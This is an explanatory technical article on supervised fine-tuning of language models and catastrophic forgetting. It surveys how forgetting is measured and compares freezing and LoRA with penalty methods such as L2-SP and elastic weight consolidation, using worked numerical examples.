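# Supervised fine-tuning of language models on human demonstrations: freezing, regularisation toward pretraining and catastrophic forgetting

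## How a pretrained model learns from demonstrations, and what it can forget

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a language model that already predicts general text well and trains it further to imitate example responses. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs a prompt with a response that a person or another model wrote. This turns a model that continues documents into one that answers questions. It also changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that encode what it learned earlier, so it can damage abilities unrelated to the demonstrations. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and they have studied it in neural networks since 1989. They still disagree about how best to prevent it.

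### From predicting text to imitating responses

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Pretraining adjusts the weights, written θ, so that a very large body of general text becomes as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, which turns the product into a sum:

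pretraining loss = −Σₜ log pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t. A token that the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token's contribution grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

A model with only this training is a pretrained model, or base model. It may know a great deal and still be awkward to use. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages that follow pretraining, gives the example of a base model that receives a question about the capital of France. It may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible document. SFT teaches the model to reply instead, and it needs very little new machinery to do so. The loss function stays the same, while the data and the set of tokens that count both change. For a prompt x and a response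 y:

SFT loss = −Σₜ log pθ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum includes only the response tokens. The prompt still influences every prediction, but developers usually exclude its tokens from the loss ("masking") because they want a model that answers users rather than one that predicts what users will type. In a conversation with several turns, some developers include every assistant reply in the loss, and others include only the last.

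Hired annotators wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built in 2022. Lambert recounts that only people could write good enough responses at that time, and that shortly after ChatGPT's release, about 10,000 human-written examples were still enough for state-of-the-art results. Models now write most demonstrations, because a strong model produces better answers at scale than most human writers can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Tülu 3, a fully published training recipe, uses about a million examples, mainly from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Datasets have also grown, from roughly 10 million training tokens in Alpaca, a popular 2023 dataset, to about 500 million in Tülu 3, by Lambert's estimate.

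The standard order after pretraining is SFT, preference training and then reinforcement learning. In preference training, the model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning, it generates answers and receives a reward for those that a program can verify as correct. Recent recipes don't always follow this order. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, went through SFT on more than 100,000 samples, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on about 800,000 samples and more reinforcement learning. Because a finished chat model has been through several stages, comparing it with its base model cannot by itself show what SFT did.

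### One training step with three possible tokens

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens and, at some point in a response, the model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It computes these from three raw scores, called logits, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the demonstration has token k at this point, the loss is −log pₖ, where pₖ is that token's probability. The gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each logit, is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for token k.

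If the demonstration has the third token, the loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30 and the gradient is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). If it has the first, the loss is 0.36 and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Training moves the logits in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the change is larger when the model gave the demonstration token a low probability. With the third token as the target, a step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would raise that token's probability from 0.10 to 0.32 and cut the first token's from 0.70 to 0.46. With the first token as the target, the same step would raise its probability only from 0.70 to 0.79. Real steps are much smaller and change the weights, which in turn change the logits.

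The gradient does not depend on why a token was improbable. A fact that is new to the model, an unfamiliar turn of phrase and an annotator's mistake all produce the same gradient, (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). The training algorithm passes this correction back through the network's layers to every weight that is free to change, and those weights also help compute predictions for unrelated prompts.

### Measuring distance, and whose text the model learns from

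Much of the literature on forgetting depends on a way of stating how far a model has moved. The usual choice is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model moves from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The first token contributes 0.7 × log 7 = 1.36, the second contributes zero because its probability did not change, and the third contributes 0.1 × log (1/7) = −0.19. The total is 1.17 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. By the same measure, the single step toward the third token moved the model by 0.16 nats, and the step toward the first moved it by 0.02. The order of the two distributions generally matters. With the order reversed, the step toward the third token is 0.21 nats.

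SFT can also be described in terms of KL divergence. Lambert explains that when the source of the training text is fixed, minimising this kind of loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the source's distribution to the model's. SFT therefore moves the model's distribution toward that of the people who wrote the demonstrations. No term in the SFT loss measures the distance from the pretrained model, so a change that ruins an old ability raises the loss only if the demonstrations exercise that ability.

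The strength of the pull depends partly on where the text came from. Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it generated itself, and off-policy otherwise. (In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses actions is called a "policy". Here the actions are tokens.) Strictly, on-policy text comes from the model as it is at that training step, but Lambert notes that work on preference training also counts text from a slightly earlier version. Demonstrations by annotators or by a different model are off-policy in either sense.

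In the three-token example, a model that samples its own training text will produce the third token only one time in ten, whereas an annotator might use it every time. The three possible gradients, weighted by the rates at which the model would generate the tokens (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), sum to exactly zero, so a model that imitates its own unselected output learns nothing on average. On-policy training therefore needs an outside signal, such as a reward or a filter that discards bad answers, and what the model learns comes from that signal.

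### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

The term "catastrophic" dates from a time when neural networks were small and psychologists used them as models of human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a 1 until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 that include a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old problems fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

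The result was awkward because it did not match how people forget. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had subjects learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The subjects forgot the first list gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, its memory of the first list collapsed. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that studied items one after another and then took a recognition test. He also found that with more learning, the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or went up and down instead of improving steadily.

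McCloskey and Cohen traced forgetting to the network's shared weights. Such a network stores all its knowledge in the same weights, which lets it generalise from old cases to new ones but also means that learning a new case disturbs the old. French treats this as part of the wider stability–plasticity problem, which is that any memory must be plastic enough to take in new material and stable enough to keep what it already holds. Fixing all the weights would make a network perfectly stable but prevent it from learning.

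McCloskey and Cohen also tried several remedies, including other learning rates and freezing some connections, but none reduced the interference satisfactorily. Only the order of training made a decisive difference. The network learned both lists when it received them together.

These numbers shouldn't be applied to language models, because the sums network had no earlier knowledge beyond the 17 facts it was about to lose. French reports that McRae and Hetherington later trained networks in advance on random samples from a highly structured domain and found that catastrophic interference disappeared from later learning, apparently because new items resembled what the network already encoded. Language is also a structured domain, and pretraining is a very large sample of it, so we might expect less forgetting in language models. Recent evidence fits this fairly well. In *Mapping Post-Training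 Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 public benchmarks. After instruction tuning, their name for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, they found gains in mathematics and low to moderate forgetting, which was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models forgot less. The comparison used released models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, whose developers had applied preference training as well as SFT, so the result reflects the combined effect of both.

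### Two measures of forgetting

Researchers usually measure forgetting in a language model in one of two ways. The more common is to run the model on established benchmarks before and after fine-tuning and report the drop. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) turns this into a formula for a model that learns several tasks in succession. With R₀ for the original score on a benchmark and Rₘ for the score after the m-th of N tasks,

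forgetting = (1/N) Σₘ (R₀ − Rₘ) / R₀ × 100%,

which is then averaged over benchmarks of the same kind. A model that scored 50 at first, 45 after one task and 40 after two would have a forgetting score of 15%.

A drop in average accuracy understates what a model has lost when gains on some questions offset losses on others. If a model starts getting twelve questions in a hundred wrong and ten others right, its accuracy falls by only two points. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar case with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on one dataset from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original only 67.2% of the time. Some of the changed answers will have been wrong both before and after, so this does not mean the model lost a third of its knowledge, but far more of its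 answers changed than the two-point drop suggests.

Harmon and colleagues object to averaging on principle. Knowing one American president, they argue, does not make up for forgetting another. They instead compare answers question by question. A question that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after counts as forgetting, and the reverse counts as "backward transfer". But most benchmarks of knowledge are multiple-choice, so guessing can look like forgetting. Two models that know nothing and guess independently on two-option questions will appear to show forgetting on a quarter of them. Harmon and colleagues therefore estimate how many changes guessing alone would cause and subtract them, assuming that a model without the answer chooses uniformly at random and that its guesses before and after training are independent. Real models often favour particular options, so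 the correction is approximate.

Guessing also makes the relative drop understate forgetting. On a four-option test, a model that starts at 30% and forgets everything will still score about 25%, a fall of only 17% by the formula above.

The second common measure of forgetting is the rise in the model's pretraining loss on text of the kind it saw before fine-tuning. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) records the rise in log perplexity (the average loss per token) on each earlier example after fine-tuning on each new task. The method needs no questions or answer key, and it covers every subject in the text. It does need the pretraining text, which many developers keep private, so outsiders often have to use a public substitute.

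Perplexity is also an average, in this case over tokens, so it can hide forgotten facts. Most tokens in ordinary prose are easy to predict from grammar and nearby words, and few carry a fact. Suppose five tokens in a 1,000-token passage state facts, and fine-tuning cuts the model's probability for each of the five from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss on each of those tokens rises by 2.2 nats, but the average over the passage rises by only 0.011, which could be mistaken for noise. *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) gives this kind of masking as a plausible reason to distrust perplexity, and instead counts how often the model's most probable token is correct. Perplexity can also overstate forgetting, because a model that has learned to write like an assistant may assign lower probability to raw web pages and still be able to answer every question about their contents.

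*Scaling Laws for Forgetting* raises another problem with using loss on real text to measure forgetting. If the original model predicted the text badly, it had little knowledge of it to forget, and comparing two poor scores is not very informative. The paper instead compares the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's, ignoring the true next token. This detects every change from earlier behaviour, but it counts both new mistakes and corrected ones as forgetting.

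None of these methods can establish whether an ability that no longer appears is permanently lost. In the early experiments, a pattern counted as forgotten if the network's output missed the target by more than a set margin. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring how long the network took to relearn the material. According to French, a network that had apparently lost everything could often recover it very quickly, though later work found deeper losses. Harmon and colleagues likewise caution that their own counts may reflect knowledge that the model retains but no longer produces when asked.

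### Five views on prevention

Researchers have proposed five main ways to preserve a model's earlier abilities during fine-tuning. The first is to freeze some or all of the pretrained weights, on the reasoning that unchanged weights keep what they encode. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), for example, trains only a small addition to each weight matrix. The second lets every weight change but adds a penalty for change, measured either in the weights themselves or, often with KL divergence, in the model's outputs compared with those of a fixed earlier copy, the reference model. The third, replay, mixes pretraining text or a substitute for it into the fine-tuning data, so that errors on the old material still contribute to the training loss. Some researchers blame forgetting on off-policy text, which the model didn't generate itself, and propose training the model on its own responses after selecting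 the good ones. The fifth and simplest proposal is to lower the learning rate so that each update changes the weights less.

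## The case for freezing the pretrained weights

A network bases its predictions on features, the numbers its layers compute from the input. The argument for freezing is that pretraining produces better features than fine-tuning could, because it covers far more text than any set of demonstrations. A few thousand demonstrations can teach a format or a narrow skill, but they cannot rebuild a feature the model needs for chemistry or French if fine-tuning damages it. On this view, developers should leave the pretrained weights alone and train as little else as possible. McCloskey and Cohen's poor results with freezing are weak evidence against this view, because their small network had few general features to protect.

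### From a new output layer to LoRA

The strictest method is linear probing, which freezes every pretrained layer and trains only a new final layer, called the head. The head scores each possible answer by taking a weighted sum of the features that the pretrained layers produce. Linear probing suits tasks with a short list of answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Training the head can neither damage nor improve the features.

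Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, compared freezing every layer except the last with training all of them, using a three-layer recurrent network they had pretrained on Wikipedia articles. On a dataset that sorts questions into six types, training only the last layer gave an error rate of 16.1%, against 6.9% for training every layer. On film reviews, training only the last layer did slightly better, with an error rate of 6.5% against 6.9%.

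Their own method, ULMFiT, freezes layers only for a while. It first trains the last layer alone, which they expected to hold the least general knowledge, and then unfreezes the next layer down after each pass through the data. Each layer's learning rate is that of the layer above divided by 2.6, so a layer two below the top has about 15% of the top layer's rate. All the rates rise briefly and then fall for the rest of training. Together these measures cut the error to 5.7% on the questions and 5.0% on the film reviews.

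Unfreezing by itself contributed little of this gain, most of which came from the learning rates. Compared with full fine-tuning, it gave the same error on the questions and was half a point better on the reviews. Howard and Ruder also inferred forgetting from the error on the new task, which reached its minimum early under full fine-tuning and then rose. They attributed the rise to overfitting and the loss of pretrained knowledge, but overfitting alone could produce the same curve.

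Adapters allow more learning than a new head while keeping every original weight frozen. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small trainable layers into the language model BERT and tested the result on 26 text classification tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the adapters came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning while adding 3.6% more parameters per task. A developer can remove the adapter to recover the original model exactly, which is not possible with methods that overwrite the weights. While the adapter is in place, however, later layers receive altered inputs, so the model's answers to unrelated prompts can also change.

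Adapters also slow a model down, because the hardware must process the extra layers one after another. In tests by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, two adapter designs added 21% and 30% to the time that a medium-sized GPT-2 model took over a single short input. LoRA avoids the delay by placing the trainable part alongside each weight matrix instead of after it. For a pretrained matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the model uses

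W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and the constant α scales the product BA. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model begins fine-tuning with exactly its pretrained behaviour. After training, the developer can add the scaled product to W₀ and store a single matrix, which takes no longer to use than the original.

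A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the total. Because A reduces an input's 4,096 numbers to 16, LoRA's addition to the layer's output depends only on those 16. If all 16 are zero, the output is the same as before fine-tuning. The inputs for which this happens form a space of 4,080 dimensions out of 4,096. This gives some reason to expect the model to retain what it learned in pretraining, although few real inputs will lie exactly in that space.

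Hu and colleagues were mainly trying to save memory and storage. They hypothesised that the weight changes a new task requires have a low "intrinsic rank", so that a small A and B would be enough. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On GLUE, LoRA slightly outscored full fine-tuning, by 87.2 to 86.4 with a model of 125 million parameters and by 91.3 to 91.1 with one of 1.5 billion. These are scores on the new tasks, so they say nothing about what the models forgot. (Freezing can also be selective, and some researchers fix only the weights that they associate with safety behaviour.)

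### Why training every weight can distort good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical argument for freezing. It analyses a two-layer linear network, in which a matrix B turns the input x into features and a head v turns the features into a prediction, v·Bx. B is already good from pretraining, while v starts at random or at zero.

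For example, suppose the correct output for an input (x₁, x₂) is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already found the right feature, B = (1, 1). The head is then a single number v, and the model only has to learn that v should be 1. Suppose also that x₂ is zero in every training example. Linear probing finds v = 1 and predicts correctly for all inputs, including those with a non-zero x₂.

Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and adjusts v and B together. The gradient for each entry of B is proportional to the matching entry of the input, so the first entry changes while the second stays at 1. Training ends when v times the first entry equals 1. With very small steps, the difference between the squares of v and the first entry stays constant, so training ends at v = 0.79 and B = (1.27, 1). The model now fits every training example, but it outputs 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1), because the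 head has adapted to a feature that changed in one direction and not in the other.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this. When the test data include directions that the training data lack and the pretrained features are good enough, the error of full fine-tuning on such data stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early does not remove it. The bound depends on how far the starting head is from the right one, which suggests training the head first with everything else frozen, then unfreezing the rest. In the small case, the head would already be at 1 when full fine-tuning began, so the training error would be zero and B would not move. They proved that this two-step method works when the pretrained features are perfect, but had no such guarantee for imperfect features. They also proved that when the features have some error, full fine-tuning does better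 than training the head alone on data like the training set, because it can correct the features.

They then ran experiments on image classifiers. For each dataset, they measured accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training images and on images of a different kind. In one case the networks trained on sketches and then had to recognise the same objects in photographs, clip art and paintings.

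| Method | Average accuracy, same kind of image | Average accuracy, different kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten tests whose images differed from the training set. In the other two, the test's makers had chosen images that closely resembled the training set. Full fine-tuning could also do better when the pretrained features were poor, and both results fit the theory. Overfitting does not seem to explain the gap, since full fine-tuning still scored 61.3% against linear probing's 67.1% when the researchers used the unfamiliar images to decide when to stop training.

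Direct measurements of the distortion gave the theory mixed support. On one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images further than those of unfamiliar ones, as predicted, but only by about 13%. Training the head first made both movements roughly twenty times smaller.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to SFT. A model that learns from demonstrations is still predicting the next token, so it keeps its pretrained output layer and has no randomly initialised one to cause the damage. The experiments also tested one task on new kinds of image, not whether a network can still do its old tasks. A more modest part of the argument does apply: demonstrations correct features only along the directions they cover, and the layers above adapt to the corrected versions.

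### Code and mathematics on Llama 2

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of retention with LoRA in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a 2023 model, on about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, and separately on about 103 million tokens of mathematics. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, searched for a good learning rate for each method, and trained for up to 16 passes through the data.

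On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rank 256 reached 0.498 and full fine-tuning 0.497. Lower ranks scored worse, with 0.358 for rank 16 and 0.417 for rank 64 after four passes. To measure forgetting, the researchers averaged the model's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After training on code, the rank-64 model averaged 0.509 and the fully fine-tuned model 0.414. Full fine-tuning therefore left the model fairly close to chance, which is about 0.33 because two of the tests mostly offer four options and the third offers two.

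Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will forget less, so the rank-64 result could partly reflect weaker learning. In code, however, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. It also forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting that left forgetting about the same.

In mathematics, LoRA's advantage in retaining earlier abilities nearly disappeared. After 16 passes, the rank-256 model scored 0.567 on those abilities and the fully fine-tuned model 0.559. Full fine-tuning also peaked slightly higher on grade-school word problems, at 0.642 against 0.634, and reached its peak in half as many passes. Biderman and colleagues judged that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off. They suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer to the pretraining text than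 code is, which would explain why even rank 64 learned them well. If so, LoRA may also have had less interference to prevent.

Neither dataset closely resembles the mixture developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. When the same researchers trained on such a mixture, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, mathematics and general knowledge, even at low ranks, and it forgot less after six passes. This result is probably more relevant to ordinary SFT than the code and mathematics experiments, although the researchers analysed it far less.

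The study also cast doubt on the hypothesis behind LoRA. Biderman and colleagues subtracted the pretrained matrices from the fully fine-tuned ones and found that the difference had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA users typically choose. However, they measured this after training on billions of tokens of raw code, not after SFT. They also note that a low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning does not usually find it.

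### Small additions with large effects

LoRA freezes the stored matrix W₀, but the model computes with the sum W₀ + (α/r)BA. The formula doesn't limit the size of the entries in A and B, so even a rank-1 update can change all 16.8 million entries of the matrix by any amount. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour can change.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined how LoRA's addition changes the pretrained matrix. They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part picks out one direction in the input, scales it by a number called a singular value and outputs the result along another direction. Parts with large singular values have the most influence on the output. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the influential parts that were already there. LoRA often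 added new ones, whose directions had a low cosine similarity to every direction in the pretrained matrix. The researchers called these "intruder dimensions".

They studied RoBERTa-base, a text classifier with 125 million parameters, and the Llama 2 models that Biderman and colleagues had trained. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning. With RoBERTa, it forgot less even though both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, so weaker learning can't fully explain LoRA's better retention. But the advantage depended on the settings. With a high learning rate, LoRA produced more intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning did, with no gain in accuracy on the new task. Fixing α at 8 also led to more intruder dimensions and more forgetting than the common choice of twice the rank.

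The number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation with forgetting of 0.97 in RoBERTa and 0.59 in Llama 2. To test whether the intruders were a cause, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular value of the largest intruder in each matrix after training. In a Llama 2 model that had learned mathematics at rank 256, cutting that value to 30% of its size reduced forgetting, measured by loss on pretraining text, by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. When they shrank pretrained parts of similar influence instead, forgetting increased.

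LoRA did worst when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. At every rank, its performance on earlier tasks fell faster than under full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks, as each task added its own intruder dimensions. The researchers merged each finished LoRA addition into the weights before starting the next task, so from the second task onward the frozen matrix was no longer the pretrained one. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate addition for each task, which would avoid the build-up of intruder dimensions. Someone must then decide which addition to load for each request, so this is little help for a general assistant that must handle every kind of prompt with one set of weights.

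### Comparisons on newer models

More recent work has narrowed the gap in learning between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. On small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps, though it needed a learning rate about ten times higher. It worked better when applied to all the weight matrices. Hu and colleagues had applied it only to the attention matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the others. In the newer experiments, attention-only LoRA did worse than LoRA on the remaining layers alone, even with a similar number of trained parameters.

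When a dataset was too large for the chosen rank, however, LoRA followed the loss curve of full fine-tuning for a while and then learned more slowly. Large batches (many examples per training step) also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, by contrast, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information a reward carries. One right-or-wrong judgement on a long answer supplies roughly one bit, whereas a demonstration supplies a target for every token. The rank-1 result is further evidence that a very small trainable addition can change behaviour substantially.

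These experiments weaken the first half of Biderman and colleagues' title, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", at least for datasets of the size that developers normally use in SFT. They leave the second half open, because Thinking Machines measured loss and reward on the new tasks but not retention. The settings also matter. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 for every rank and found nothing better, whereas Biderman and colleagues had found that at rank 256 an α of 512 did much better than 32. A fixed α at high rank resembles the setup that Shuttleworth and colleagues associated with more forgetting. The best settings for learning a new task are quite possibly not the best for keeping old abilities, and an experiment that measures only the new task would not show this.

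Researchers have proposed dozens of modifications to LoRA, many of them meant to bring it closer to full fine-tuning. *LoFT* (Tastan, 2026) describes one that also adjusts the training algorithm's running averages of past gradients to match those full fine-tuning would have used. It reportedly narrows the performance gap substantially.

Claims of this kind depend on how well standard LoRA was tuned for the comparison. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments on 22 language and image tasks. Results depended far more on the learning rate than on any other setting, and with a well-chosen rate, standard LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

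He and colleagues review earlier work on forgetting but make no new comparison. Besides the Llama 2 studies, they describe Ghosh and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning with LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, and concentrates the shift in places such as the start of a sentence. One would hope to see this pattern when a frozen model learns a format. Newer evidence is mixed, and in one 2026 experiment LoRA learned less and forgot more.

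## The case for penalising change in weights or outputs

LoRA restricts which numbers can change, but a small addition can still change behaviour a great deal. A penalty instead leaves every weight free to move and adds a term to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the demonstrations + λ × distance from the pretrained model

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training keeps a change only if it lowers the loss on the demonstrations by more than it raises the penalty.

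### Distance from the pretrained weights

The simplest measure of distance is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, named this penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

penalty = (α/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ⁰ is the pretrained value of weight i, and α is the strength of the penalty. The formula differs only slightly from weight decay, which penalises the squared size of each weight. Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero, which in a pretrained model means away from the value it learned in pretraining.

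Li and colleagues worked out the effect of L2-SP for a simplified loss. If the new loss has curvature h along some direction, training moves the model a fraction h/(h + α) of the way from its pretrained position to the position that fits the new data best. With α = 0.01, the model moves 99% of the way when h is 1 and 9% when h is 0.001. The model therefore stays near its starting point in directions that hardly affect the new loss.

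They tested the penalty on ResNet-101, an image classifier. To measure forgetting, they put the original output layer back after fine-tuning and tested the network on the old task again. Before fine-tuning, accuracy on the old task was 54.7% for the network later fine-tuned on indoor scenes and 76.7% for the others.

| New task | New-task accuracy, weight decay | New-task accuracy, L2-SP | Old-task points lost, weight decay | Old-task points lost, L2-SP |
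|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP also gave better accuracy on the new task than freezing the first layers and fine-tuning the rest with weight decay, no matter how many layers were frozen. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirmed the gain on new tasks for the object photographs, but found L2-SP worse than weight decay on datasets that differ from ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in pretraining. Staying close to the pretrained weights helps with a new task only if they suit that task reasonably well.

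### Deriving a separate price for each weight

L2-SP treats all weights alike, although a model's old abilities depend on some far more than on others. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a penalty that takes this into account, called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They derived it from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a setting of the weights in light of the data. Suppose a network learns from old data A and then from new data B, and that the two datasets are independent given the weights. Then

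log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − constant

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on the new data. The old data enter only through the second term, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights was after training on A. If that term could be stored, the old data would no longer be needed.

Storing it exactly is not feasible for a large network, so EWC approximates it. Training on A ends, ideally, at a peak of log p(θ | A), where the slope is zero. Call this point θ*. Close to a peak, a smooth function falls away like a parabola, at a rate that depends on its curvature. EWC estimates the curvature with the Fisher information matrix F, which equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum but requires only first derivatives to compute. This gives

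log p(θ | A) ≈ constant − ½ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)(θⱼ − θⱼ*)

The last step drops every entry of F that links two different weights, which leaves one number Fᵢ per weight. Changing the sign and adding an adjustable strength λ produces the EWC loss:

EWC loss = loss on B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ is the average squared derivative of log pθ(y | x) with respect to weight i, where the inputs x come from the old data and the outputs y come from the old model's predictions. If Fᵢ is large, a small change in that weight would alter the old predictions considerably, so the penalty for changing it is larger.

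Suppose a model has two weights with Fisher values 100 and 1, which change by d₁ and d₂. The new task's loss is ½(d₁ + d₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever the two changes add up to 1. The old loss rises by ½(100d₁² + d₂²). The penalty strength is 0.01.

The plain distance penalty adds ½ × 0.01 × (d₁² + d₂²). It penalises both weights equally, so they move by the same amount, d. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2d − 1 + 0.01d = 0, so d is about 0.50, and the old loss rises by about 12.5.

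EWC instead adds ½ × 0.01 × (100d₁² + d₂²). Setting both derivatives to zero gives d₂ = 100d₁ and d₁ = 1/102, so the first weight moves by about 0.01 and the second by about 0.98. The old loss rises by only about 0.49, and the new loss falls almost to zero, as it does under the plain penalty. The plain penalty would need a strength of about 8 to protect the old task equally well, and the new loss would then fall only from 0.50 to 0.32.

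The differences in real networks have been much smaller. When Li and colleagues added Fisher values to L2-SP, the loss on old tasks shrank by a further 0.4 to 0.6 points, and accuracy on the new tasks did not improve.

### The same formula as a distance between outputs

The EWC penalty also approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs. If the weights change by a small amount δ, then, averaged over the old inputs,

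D(old outputs ‖ new outputs) ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ

This follows from expanding the new log probability of each output in powers of δ. The first-order terms, weighted by the old model's probabilities, sum to zero for the same reason the gradients did in the earlier three-token example. The second-order terms give the expression above. EWC keeps only the terms of that expression where i = j.

We can check the quadratic formula on the three-token example by treating the three logits as the weights. The full step toward the third token moved the model by 0.16 nats. The formula gives 0.12, or 0.09 with only the terms that EWC keeps. For a step one-tenth the size, the formula with all its terms gives 0.00119, against a true value of 0.00123. The approximation can therefore understate how much the outputs have changed when the weights move far.

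### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. They made each task by choosing a new random rearrangement of the pixels and applying it to every image, so the tasks were equally hard but required different solutions. A small network trained on them one after another in the ordinary way forgot the first. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network forgot much less of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC it learned both, and went on to learn many more tasks with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results on shuffled and rotated digits in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC significantly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed new learning.

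In a harder test, a single network was trained on ten Atari games, returning to each at intervals. Each game was worth at most one point, for human-level play, and random play scored zero. Under ordinary training, the network's total stayed below one. With EWC it learned several games, but its total was lower than that of ten separate networks. The system also had a module that recognised which game was on screen, and it kept a store of recent play and a few reserved weights for each game, so EWC was not its only protection against forgetting.

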